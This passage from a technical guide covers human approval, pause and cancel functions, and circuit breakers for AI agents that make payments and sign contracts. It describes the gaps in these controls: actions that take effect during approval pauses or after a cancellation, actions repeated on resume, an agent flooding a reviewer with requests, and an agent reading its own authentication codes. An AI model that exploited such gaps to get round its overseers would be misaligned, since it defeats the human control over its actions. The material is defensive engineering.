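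*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement for agents that manage servers. The agent has no network route to the systems it manages, and the credentials are held by tool servers behind a gateway that checks requests. The paper gives no measurements for this proposal, but the reasoning also applies to payments.

### The $48,000 invoice after approval

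Suppose the agent asks on Monday morning to pay the invoice to the supplier's long-standing account. A finance manager approves at 10:00, and the approval expires at 17:00. Before the payment goes out, an email arrives with "new bank details", and at 14:00 the agent submits the payment with the new account.

| Term | Approved at 10:00 | Submitted at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier | The supplier |
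| Account | Ending 4417 | Ending 9082 |
| Amount | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Invoice number | 2071 | 2071 |
| Hash | h₁ | h₂ |

The adapter computes h₂ and rejects the payment because h₂ doesn't match h₁, even though three of the four terms are the same. Paying the new account requires a new confirmation, ideally on a screen that shows both account numbers side by side.

The morning's approval still matches the old account, but if the supplier has changed banks, paying that account could also be a mistake. The harness should put the first approval on hold until someone confirms which account is right.

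If the connection drops after the adapter sends a payment but before it receives a reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the adapter retry the request with an idempotency key, which is derived from the approval record and makes a repeated request take effect only once. This works only if the bank's system supports such keys.

### The guarded-commit design

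Bindschaedler and colleagues make approval part of the workflow that carries out the action. An append-only log, to which the software can add entries but not alter old ones, stores each decision and the evidence behind it. The adapter then executes an action only if four conditions hold:

1. **The approval covers the path taken.** A company might have one route for ordinary invoices and another for urgent ones. The record must show that the route the software actually followed included the required confirmation step. The model never supplies this record of the route.
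2. **The policy is pinned.** The system fixes the version of the rules, and the state of the log, when the transaction starts. The decision must have been made under those same versions.
3. **The artifact is identical.** The payment or document must match the hash in the approval. If the reviewer edits it, the record holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter may use only the result.
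4. **Any reuse or automation is valid.** The system can reuse an old decision only if the context matches exactly, the policy is the same and the earlier reviewer's authority still suffices. It must also write a new record. An automatic rule counts only if the checks it declares have passed.

Under the second condition, if a company bans payments to a supplier at noon, the morning's rules still apply to a transaction that began at 11:00. To block that payment, the company would need to cancel open transactions when it tightens a rule, or add a check of current facts like the one Santos-Grueiro proposes.

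Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design on 271,035 records of past work: 236,532 translations, 33,056 code reviews and 1,447 writing suggestions. Of these records, 252,386 included the finished work, and replaying them reproduced the stored hash every time. The result is reassuring but modest, since it mainly confirms that the system can rebuild the same content and hash it consistently. In a separate test on 999 invented workflows, the software accepted every sound plan and rejected every plan with a missing, wrong or incomplete confirmation step.

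Reusing decisions through exact matching would have avoided only 0.9% of the code reviews, compared with 16.8% of the translation reviews and 72% of the decisions on writing suggestions. An additional rule let short, supposedly low-risk translations skip review, but in about 63% of the extra cases it skipped, the outcome differed from the human reviewer's original decision. The researchers could use the log to trace the disagreement to that rule.

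Reusing approvals would probably save little work on invoices, because each invoice has its own number and date. A company could leave those details out of the comparison to get more matches, but then a duplicate invoice would look like one that someone had already approved.

These results show that the design is feasible, but they include no comparison with an approval process already in use, so they don't show that it works better than one. None of the records involved payments or contracts. The records also lacked proof of the reviewers' authority, so the check of that authority ran only on made-up data. The guarantee assumes that the adapter, the log and the software that manages transactions all work as specified.

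### Dynamic linking in EU payments

EU payment law already ties some approvals to the amount and the payee. Strong customer authentication requires a payer to prove their identity with at least two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. For remote payments, Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 also requires dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues summarise it, the authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. A code for paying a supplier's existing account therefore wouldn't release the money to a fraudster's account.

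The regulation has exemptions, including one for certain corporate payment systems, so a company should ask its bank whether linking applies to the channel its agent uses. Dynamic linking also doesn't tie the code to every term of an invoice, such as the invoice number, so a company can't rely on it to detect two approved payments for the same bill. It also depends on keeping the code away from the agent. If the code arrives in a mailbox the agent can read, the agent may be able to supply both elements itself.

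The proposed Payment Services Regulation, which would replace the wider framework and govern strong customer authentication, is not yet law. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the Council adopted its first-reading position on 29 October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the indicative date for Parliament's final vote. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029. PwC Legal (2026) expects most of the technical standards under the package within 12 to 18 months of entry into force. Until the new rules apply, companies should work from the 2018 regulation.

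### Payment mandates, and what an advance mandate leaves open

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses hashes and signatures to control purchases by shopping agents. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes authentication standards, on 28 April 2026 (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). Google published version 0.2 with the donation, and Kodathala and colleagues tested that version in their October paper. FIDO working groups are still developing the standard, so details may change.

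AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. When the user is present, the merchant signs the final basket. The user then sees the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids a language model from running. If the user approves, the surface signs two "closed mandates", one for the merchant and one for the companies that handle the payment. Both are tied to the hash of the merchant's signed basket, so neither works for a different basket or price.

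An open mandate lets the agent buy when the user is away. The user approves limits in advance, such as which merchants and items are acceptable and a budget. The agent later chooses a basket within those limits and signs the closed mandates with its own key, which the open mandate identifies. The merchant and payment companies check that the purchase fits the limits, but no person approves the exact purchase.

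An open mandate therefore lets the agent choose the merchant, item, price and time of purchase within its limits. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the budget, but "near the main stage" has to be turned into a list of acceptable tickets or left to the agent's judgment. The agent would also stay within its mandate if it paid $990 for tickets on sale elsewhere for $600.

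To limit misuse of an open mandate, the protocol recommends the shortest practical expiry and bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. A merchant that is unsure whether a purchase meets the conditions can bring the user back to approve it.

Kodathala and colleagues tried to break the link between a mandate and its terms, and AP2's own code rejected every attempt. They did find two weaknesses in how developers might use the code. The sample approval screen shows a name that the merchant chose, while the mandate relies on the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same. Also, a budget applies to the combined total of several purchases only if the developer keeps a running total.

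AP2 isn't yet well suited to the $48,000 invoice. It assumes a checkout that the merchant has signed, and its overview says the initial version supports cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. But suppliers could usefully sign their invoices, including the bank details, as merchants sign checkouts in AP2. A fraudster would then need the supplier's key to fake a convincing change of account.

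### Approving a contract

For the 12-month renewal, the approval should contain the hash of the final document. If the supplier sends a new version with a 90-day notice period instead of 30, the hash changes and the adapter does not sign. If the company's lawyer makes the edit during review, the record ties the approval to the edited version, under the third condition of the guarded-commit design.

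The company must decide which files count as part of the document. A renewal may incorporate the supplier's standard terms through a web link, and the supplier can change that page without changing the contract's text. The company should save a copy of the linked terms and hash it along with the contract. Adding an electronic signature usually changes the file, so the adapter should compare hashes just before it submits the document for signature.

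The person who approves a contract must also have the authority to sign it. A department head might be authorized to sign contracts worth up to $20,000, while the renewal costs $30,000 over its full term. The guarded-commit design lets a company specify what authority a reviewer needs for each kind of action. The company should check that authority again just before signing, in case the person has changed jobs since approving the contract. Many companies also require two signatures on large contracts. The current design doesn't cover approvals by several people, though Bindschaedler and colleagues sketch how to add them.

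### Approving the wrong details

In the original version of the example, the fraudster's account is already on the invoice when the reviewer sees it. If the reviewer approves, the hash matches, the approval is fresh, and the adapter works as designed, sending $48,000 to the fraudster. Mistaken approval may well be the more common failure, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers stopped. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish that a reviewer made the right decision.

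Binding also doesn't stop an agent from wearing a reviewer down with repeated requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding a modelled human approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even though their own gateway limited requests. Those percentages are rough because the model rests on assumptions about how people behave.

Catching a wrong account requires information from outside the invoice. Banks can supply some of it by comparing the payee's name with the account number. The Paypers reports that euro-area providers have had to offer this check on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, and providers in other EU countries must do so by 9 July 2027. The check can expose an account in a stranger's name, but it may not help if the fraudster's account is in a name close to the supplier's.

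The approval can also include the phone call to the supplier. The guarded-commit design lets a company specify what evidence a reviewer must have, so the adapter could block any payment to a changed account if there was no record of the call. The check would still rely on the reviewer's report that the call took place, unless the phone system supplied the record.

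## Whether a paused agent has really stopped

An approval is only useful if the payment waits while the reviewer decides. To make it wait, many companies use an open-source framework with ready-made functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out an agent, but those functions often stop less than their names suggest.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a July preprint, tested these functions in six frameworks. Khan, an independent researcher, is its only author and also built the repair it recommends. However, his core tests don't use a language model, so they involve little chance, and he got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

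### Four promises

Khan tests four promises that a person pressing "pause" or "reject" would probably take for granted:

1. While the agent waits for a decision, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. Resuming the agent doesn't repeat an action.
4. Once the software has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing more takes effect.

In this reference, the commit point is the moment an action takes effect. Each of Khan's test programs writes to a log at that moment, so the log shows when the action happened and how many times. He decided what would count as a failure before running each test.

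Khan infers the four promises from the functions' names and documentation, and no framework formally guarantees all of them. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, says its interrupts "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which sounds like a pause of the whole job. Khan calls his results a mismatch between what operators expect and what the software does, and leaves it to the maintainers to say which behaviours are bugs.

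| Framework and version | Action finishes during a pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
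| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval before an action | No result | Yes, on a worker thread | Lands late, before the error appears |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### An action that finishes during the wait

Suppose the company's agent asks, in a single reply, to pay the $48,000 invoice and sign the 12-month renewal. The developer has required approval only for the payment, expecting the pause to stop everything else too.

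1. The framework starts both actions at the same time.
2. The payment reaches its approval request and stops.
3. The signing action carries on, because nothing has told it to wait. The signed renewal goes to the supplier.
4. The framework saves its state and reports that the agent has paused.
5. The finance manager sees the request, distrusts the new account and rejects it. The company hasn't paid the invoice, but it has renewed the contract for a year.

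The manager couldn't have prevented this by responding faster, because the renewal went out before the approval request appeared on screen. In one of Khan's demonstrations, a real web request reached its server 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. When he varied the pause from zero to two seconds, the action went through in all 20 runs at every setting.

This happens because frameworks run independent actions in parallel to save time, and an approval request suspends only the branch that made it. All five frameworks that offer an approval before an action failed this test. They represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a version of LangGraph for another programming language. CrewAI requests feedback from a person only after the tool has run, so it had no such pause to test.

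To find out which actions still take effect while a workflow is paused for approval, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, which works in rounds and finishes every action in one round before starting the next. Each workflow contained one approval and one to three actions with outside effects. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval took effect during the pause. None of the 331 actions on parallel branches in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch.

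On LangGraph, at least, a payment therefore waits if the developer puts it behind its own approval. The danger is that a developer will run an action alongside an approval, thinking the pause covers both. In the example, a separate approval for the renewal would have held the signature too. A developer who knows about the fault can avoid it fairly easily, but the documentation doesn't help much. LangChain's page on interrupts explains how to answer several pauses at once, but doesn't mention what happens to an action running alongside one.

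### How often models trigger the fault

In the workflows Khan tested with real models, the fault appeared when a model requested a consequential action together with something else. To measure how often this happened, he ran each model 100 times on each of ten tasks he had written. GPT-4o did this in 14% of the runs in which it called the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

He then connected live models to LangGraph and ran three tasks that tend to produce combined requests. The consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

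| Model | Actions that took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

With GPT-4o, the same test gave 121 of 300 on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

These rates mostly reflect how often the models combined requests, because every combined request led to a leak. They also depend on Khan's workflow, which put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. A developer who had put the action behind its own approval would not have seen these failures. The 215 runs show that the fault can occur with real models, but they don't give a failure rate for a well-built payment agent.

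Ordinary tasks triggered it much less often. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks written by other researchers. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. Of the 71 turns that included a consequential action, none combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did. Khan therefore calls the fault latent in everyday use, because the framework would let the action through but the models rarely create the conditions for it.

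A payment agent may request several actions at once more often than a customer-service agent does. Khan gave GPT-4o five kinds of task that required two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying people, and it requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. Paying a list of invoices looks more like those tasks than like a customer-service chat. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

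Khan also searched public bug reports and found 13 that directly described failures of stop functions. Six involved repeated work, two involved cancellation, and five involved several pauses at once. None of those five described an action going through while someone was deciding, though users may not have noticed. For now, the evidence that real users encounter this last problem is weaker than the evidence for repeated and late actions.

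### Actions that repeat on resume

A reviewer may take hours to answer, and the program may restart in the meantime, so the framework has to save the agent's place. LangGraph divides a workflow into steps called nodes. When the reviewer answers, LangGraph reruns the paused node from its first line, according to LangChain's Python and JavaScript documentation.

In LangGraph, a node that pays a $5,000 deposit and then asks for approval to pay the balance will pay the deposit again when it receives an answer. Khan confirmed this kind of repeat in both versions. Three other frameworks avoided it by keeping a record of finished work.

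LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node, and to make anything before the pause safe to repeat. It also recommends rechecking outside facts after a long wait, since a price may have changed. This is sound advice, but every developer has to know and follow it. One developer complained in a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, that splitting nodes in two felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime".

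Crashes can also make an agent repeat work. In *Resume Means Resume*, a follow-up from August, Khan (2026) forcibly shut down LangGraph 1.2.9, which then repeated work it had already recorded as finished. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed work when it restored a saved run, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex, by contrast, tells developers to expect some code to run again. A payment step that was safe in one framework may therefore pay twice after a company moves its agent to another.

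Another cause is answering the same approval request twice. Khan had several processes resume one paused job at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process ran the action, and in the rest nearly all did. When he used two separate machines, both ran it in all 10 attempts. A finance manager who double-clicks "Approve" could cause the same problem if the web server sends each click to a different worker.

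The single-use approval number from the previous section prevents this, as long as all the workers check it in the same database. In Khan's similar fix, the first process claims the approval before running anything, and the database rejects the others. In another forum thread, *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, a contributor gives simpler advice, to queue simultaneous requests for the same saved job.

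### Actions that land after a cancellation

Software often runs a slow tool on a worker thread, a separate line of execution, so that the rest of the program doesn't have to wait. Cancelling the agent may stop only the code waiting for the result, while the tool keeps running. If a payment tool takes eight seconds to send an order and the manager cancels after three, the screen can show "cancelled" five seconds before the money leaves.

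Khan found this problem in all five Python frameworks. Three of them cancelled cleanly when he wrote the tool as asynchronous code, because such code regularly hands control back to the framework, which can then stop it. LangGraph.js let the action through even with asynchronous code, because JavaScript can't interrupt it from outside. So whether "cancel" works depends on how someone wrote the tool, which the manager can't know.

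The frameworks varied more in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan used the one in the programming language, and the action took effect after the timeout appeared. CrewAI kept its caller waiting past the deadline until the action finished, and only then reported a timeout. OpenAI's toolkit did not allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which at least alerts the developer before any money moves. A misleading timeout is especially risky for payments because people naturally respond by trying again.

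CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a clearer design, in which the developer chooses whether "cancel" interrupts the agent immediately or waits for the current tool calls to finish. Waiting makes it possible to tell more reliably which payments have gone out, but it also lets payments in progress complete.

Khan's results apply to particular versions, and maintainers may have changed the code since. He notes that LangGraph has a partial fix for parallel pauses, but that a request for the general fix was still open in July. By August, he had found that version 1.2.9 fixed two other faults from earlier LangGraph releases. The maintainers don't appear to have published a reply to the preprint.

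*Airlock* (November 2026) suggests that cancellation remains unreliable. It lists no stop or cancel function for CrewAI 1.15.28, where human review still comes after execution. It also reports that under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

### Putting a gate outside the framework

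The simplest way to keep actions from finishing during a pause is to run consequential actions one at a time. This would do little harm to a payment agent, since an invoice can usually wait a few seconds while the previous one is paid. But running actions in sequence doesn't prevent a restarted node from repeating a payment or a cancelled tool from making one late.

Replacing the framework may not solve every problem either. Khan tested Temporal, a system that records completed actions so that a job can continue after a crash. It prevented the repeated action, but it still let through a parallel action during the wait and some late actions. Temporal's documentation contains no guarantee against either problem.

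Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. A short piece of code around each tool, known as a wrapper, must ask the gate for permission before acting. It sends an identifier for the agent's current run, an idempotency key for the action, and a flag saying whether the action needs approval. The gate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
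2. If it has already released the same action in that run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The wrapper performs an action only after the gate releases it. The framework can still start two actions together, rerun a node or leave a thread running after a cancellation, but each of these now produces a request that the gate can refuse. If a payment tool finishes preparing five seconds after a cancellation, its request fails the first check.

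The idempotency key has to stay the same when the software repeats a request, so it could be made from the supplier and invoice number, for example. If the software generated a random key for each attempt, the gate would treat every retry as a new payment. SoundGate also stores keys separately for each run, so the same invoice could pass the gate in two different runs. The company's accounting system or bank would have to detect the duplicate.

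The gate records a release before the wrapper sends the payment. If the wrapper crashes between these steps, the gate will reject the retry as a duplicate and the invoice will remain unpaid. An unpaid invoice is usually better than a double payment, but someone has to compare the gate's record with the bank's.

Ordinary code, not the AI model, must set the approval flag. An early version of SoundGate released a held action if the wrapper resubmitted it with the flag switched off. Khan found this bug through randomised testing and fixed it. He also gives machine-checked proofs of the gate's core logic, but they apply to a model of the program, and he relies on extensive testing to show that the real code matches that model.

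### The gate's condition and cost

Like the harness checks described earlier, SoundGate works only if nothing can bypass it. Khan also tested a setup in which the operating system blocks a tool from every network address except the gate's. If someone forgets to add the wrapper, the tool then returns an error instead of making a payment. Credential confinement, which keeps the bank login with the adapter, serves the same purpose.

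When every action passed through the gate, SoundGate blocked all the failures Khan had found in the six frameworks. In the live test, the number of runs with leaks fell from 215 of 1,200 to zero. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python, but Khan expects most of the work to be finding every tool that needs a wrapper.

He ran 20 τ-bench retail tasks with the gate and 20 without it to see whether the gate interfered with legitimate work. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while a typical task took about 37 seconds. The test approved every change instantly, so it leaves out the time a human reviewer would take. Twenty changes are also too few to rule out an occasional mistaken refusal.

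A payment gate should save each decision to disk before replying, or a crash could erase the record of a cancellation. In Khan's load tests, saving first raised the median delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still trivial for a bank transfer.

The more noticeable drawback is that payments stop whenever the gate is down, because the wrapper has to fail closed. Unanswered requests also wait indefinitely unless the company adds a time limit. Khan tested a time limit that automatically rejects unanswered requests.

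### Tests for a payment agent

A company can check most of this without moving real money by connecting the agent to a fake bank that records every order it receives. The fake bank's record is more reliable than the agent's own log, which may miss a payment sent after the pause.

Some faults depend on timing, so a single pass proves little. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a stop test that failed once in ten runs for no reason its developers could find, and recommends repeating the tests most prone to timing faults thirty times. It also describes a fault in which a person stops the agent, then clicks "Allow" on a request still on the screen, and the action runs. These tests cover the main failures:

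1. Have the agent request two payments at once, both of which should wait for approval. Leave the request open for several minutes. The bank should receive nothing.
2. Reject a payment, then make the harness submit it again. The bank should still receive nothing.
3. Approve a payment, then shut down the harness just after it sends the order and restart it. The bank should receive one order.
4. Send the same approval from two machines at the same moment. The bank should receive one order.
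5. Cancel the agent while the payment tool is still preparing an order, then wait longer than the slowest tool takes. Do the same with a timeout. No order should arrive after the software reports the stop.
6. Stop the agent while an approval request is open, then click "Approve". The bank should receive nothing.
7. Switch off the gate and request a payment. The harness should refuse it.
8. Call the bank from a tool that has no wrapper. The call should fail.

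## Circuit breakers that trip without a person

With a circuit breaker, the harness halts payments itself as soon as they cross a measured limit. A stop command does nothing until someone decides to use it, and if an agent sends payments faster than anyone reads the records, much of the money may be gone by then.

### How much money leaves before the halt

Suppose the invented company's agent falls into a loop and keeps paying small invoices that it has already paid. The loss is roughly

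loss ≈ r × a × T + F

where r is the number of payments per minute and a is their average amount. T is the time from the first bad payment's arrival at the bank until the harness stops releasing payments. F is the value of payments in flight, which the harness has released but which haven't yet arrived.

At 20 payments a minute, each for $400, the agent spends $8,000 a minute. If it takes 2.5 minutes to detect and stop the loop, the company loses $20,000. If each payment takes eight seconds to reach the bank, two or three more are still on their way when the agent stops, which adds about $1,100.

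The time to detect and stop matters most, because it can vary so widely:

| How the company finds out | T | Loss, before payments in flight |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic rule | 10 seconds | about $1,300 |
| A person watching the screen | 2.5 minutes | $20,000 |
| A person who checks now and then | 45 minutes | $360,000 |
| A person who arrives the next morning | 15 hours | $7.2 million, or whatever is in the account |

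These times are illustrative. By the same formula, slowing the agent down would also reduce the loss. The company pays about 30 invoices per working day, so a limit of two payments a minute would rarely delay anything. In this example, it would cut the loss over 2.5 minutes from $20,000 to $2,000.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Even people who are watching can take a long time to work out what is wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) documented an expensive case at the stockbroker Knight Capital in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which gives the figures. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

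Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, which led to over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and lost more than $460 million on them.

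A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. The old code on that server no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning it before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

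The staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers too. Halting trading before diagnosing the fault would have been much safer.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so an automatic halt at the limit would probably have come within seconds.

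An agent's breaker should count payments in the adapter, the component that sends them to the bank. If it counted only the model's tool calls, a faulty payment tool could send one request 50 times and the breaker would count it once. Knight had a similar gap. It checked orders before they reached the router, but had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out.

### Closed, open and half-open

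A circuit breaker has three states, which take their names from electrical wiring. When it is closed, actions pass and the breaker keeps count. When a count crosses its limit, the breaker opens, and the harness refuses every further action of that kind. After someone reviews the problem, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few actions through as a test. It closes again if they go as expected and reopens if any goes wrong.

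In ordinary web software, a breaker often becomes half-open by itself after a set time, because a test request costs almost nothing. Testing a payment agent uses real money, so a person should look into the trip first. The company might then allow five test payments of up to $1,000 each, putting at most $5,000 at risk. All five would go to long-standing accounts, and the company would check each one against the bank's record before sending the next.

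While the breaker is open, approved payments should wait too, and they shouldn't all go out at once when it closes. Some approvals will have expired, and staff may have paid urgent invoices by hand, in which case releasing the queue would pay those invoices again.

### Triggers for payments and contracts

The breaker needs limits that a malfunctioning agent would cross and a healthy one rarely would. For the invented company, they might look like this:

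| Trigger | Example limit | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Total spent in a rolling window, excluding payments a person confirmed | $10,000 in any hour | A loop, or a burst of small fraudulent invoices |
| New payees | 3 in any 24 hours | Fraud spread over several accounts |
| Repeated refusals | 3 in a row | An agent that keeps attempting something forbidden |
| Duplicate invoices | 2 attempts in a day to pay a bill again | A restarted agent that has lost its place |
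| Total commitments signed | $60,000 in any 30 days | An agent that accepts every renewal offer |

A rolling window covers a fixed length of time up to the present. With a limit per calendar day, an agent could spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. For contracts, the total should include the cost over each contract's minimum term.

Limits on individual payments don't replace these totals. Knight had a limit on the price of each order, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders, and it wouldn't have stopped a large number of orders at normal prices. In a non-binding briefing from February 2026, the EU securities regulator ESMA said that it expects firms whose algorithms split a large order into small ones to check the cumulative size of the small orders as well, partly to catch loops.

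The running total described earlier, which prompts a request for confirmation, can work alongside a breaker with a higher limit. ESMA recommends a similar pairing for trading firms. A "soft block" warns the trader as an order approaches a limit, and the trader may override it. A "hard block" stops the order, and the trader can't bypass it by changing the limit or splitting the order.

### Reserving money before it leaves

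A hard cap limits the loss only if the harness sets money aside before sending each payment. Let C be the cap, S the total already reserved in the current window, and a the new amount. The harness refuses the payment and opens the breaker if

S + a > C

Otherwise, it adds a to S and then sends the payment. As with single-use approvals, the check and the addition have to be a single database operation.

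The harness counts every payment before sending it, so the total includes payments in flight and can't exceed C in any window, however fast the agent works or slowly people react. With a cap of $10,000 an hour, the looping agent would send 25 payments of $400 in 75 seconds, and the harness would block the next one.

A cap that the harness checks afterwards gives no such guarantee. Suppose the harness reads the bank's record every five minutes and stops if the total exceeds $10,000. The agent can send 100 payments, worth $40,000, before the first reading. In general, the overshoot can reach

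r × a × d + F

where d is the delay before the harness sees what the agent has spent. A late check is an alarm. It may shorten T in the earlier formula, but the loss still depends on how fast the agent is paying.

The harness should free reserved money early only if the bank confirms that the payment failed. A timeout isn't enough.

An agent that spent $9,900 every hour would spend $237,600 a day without tripping the hourly breaker, so the company also needs daily and monthly caps. All three limits cover only payments that pass through the harness.

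### Trading rules and where payments differ

US and EU trading rules both require automatic limits on orders. The US market access rule, set out in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), is in force. It requires brokers with direct access to trading venues to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds or appear to be erroneous. The rule's text, reproduced in Nasdaq's *SEC Rule 15c3-5*, calls for rejecting orders that would take a firm or customer over its threshold, so brokers must check orders before sending them.

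Knight's limits failed this test. Some of its trading groups had position limits, but these didn't count outstanding orders. Its main monitoring tool tracked only completed trades and couldn't block new orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Under Article 15, these firms must count every order against their limits as soon as they send it. They must also cap how many times a strategy can run. Once a strategy reaches the cap, the system shuts off until a designated staff member turns it back on. This is the nearest legal parallel to a breaker that stays open until someone reviews the problem.

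Article 12 requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. A payment harness should keep the same kind of record, so that the company can halt one faulty agent and leave the others running.

The comparison with trading no longer holds once money has moved. A firm can withdraw an unexecuted order because it is only an offer to trade, but a settled transfer is past the commit point, and often only the recipient can return the money. Trading venues also have powers that a company paying an invoice lacks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders on request if the member can't do so for technical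 reasons, and to revoke completed trades after certain malfunctions of the venue's own systems.

Knight could also trade out of its unwanted positions, so it lost only about 7% of their value. A company that pays a fraudster may lose everything it sent. But most payments can wait an hour, whereas a delayed trade may miss its price, so a payment breaker can be stricter.

A company can have the harness hold each unconfirmed payment for an hour, while it can still be cancelled. If the breaker counts payments as they enter the queue, a trip within an hour of the first bad payment stops all the bad payments before any money leaves. The hold does little against a single plausible invoice.

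Another approach is to arrange compensation in advance. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller organisations. Providers of an agent service would post collateral before handling a customer's money, and an underwriter could agree to cover losses for a premium. The researchers say the main difficulty will be pricing the risk. A hard cap might help by giving the underwriter a maximum loss to work from.

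### Breakers in current agents

Claude Code has a circuit breaker that counts its classifier's refusals. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, the harness stops the agent and escalates to the user after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user interface, the harness ends the process.

An agent that alternates forbidden actions with harmless ones may never reach three refusals in a row, but the session total will still catch it. Neither limit would catch the payment loop if the classifier classified each $400 payment as acceptable, so a payment agent also needs a spending cap.

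Podala Narasimha proposes a broader breaker for agents that manage servers on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The breaker trips after repeated failed repairs to the same component, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. A person then takes over. Each agent also has a budget for tool calls, changes, computing and money.

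In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent keeps restarting a service when the fault is in a database, which makes the outage worse. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, since they don't need an attacker. The claim is plausible, though the paper offers no data for it.

The third trigger, a change that doesn't help, would suit payments well. Suppose a supplier credits a payment to the wrong customer and keeps sending reminders. The agent may respond to each reminder by paying again. If the first payment doesn't stop the reminders, the harness should block a second payment and prompt someone to call the supplier.

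### False trips

A breaker that trips without good reason can leave suppliers unpaid, and employees too if it covers payroll. Each additional trigger makes a false trip more likely. If each of the five triggers misfired on 1% of working days, the company's payments would stop about once a month.

How often a breaker trips by mistake depends on the design of its trigger. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If these mistakes were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million, while a session would reach 20 in total after about 5,000 actions on average. In practice, mistakes probably cluster, because an agent may retry an action that the classifier has misread. Until the breaker trips, a wrongly blocked action usually means only that the agent has to retry once.

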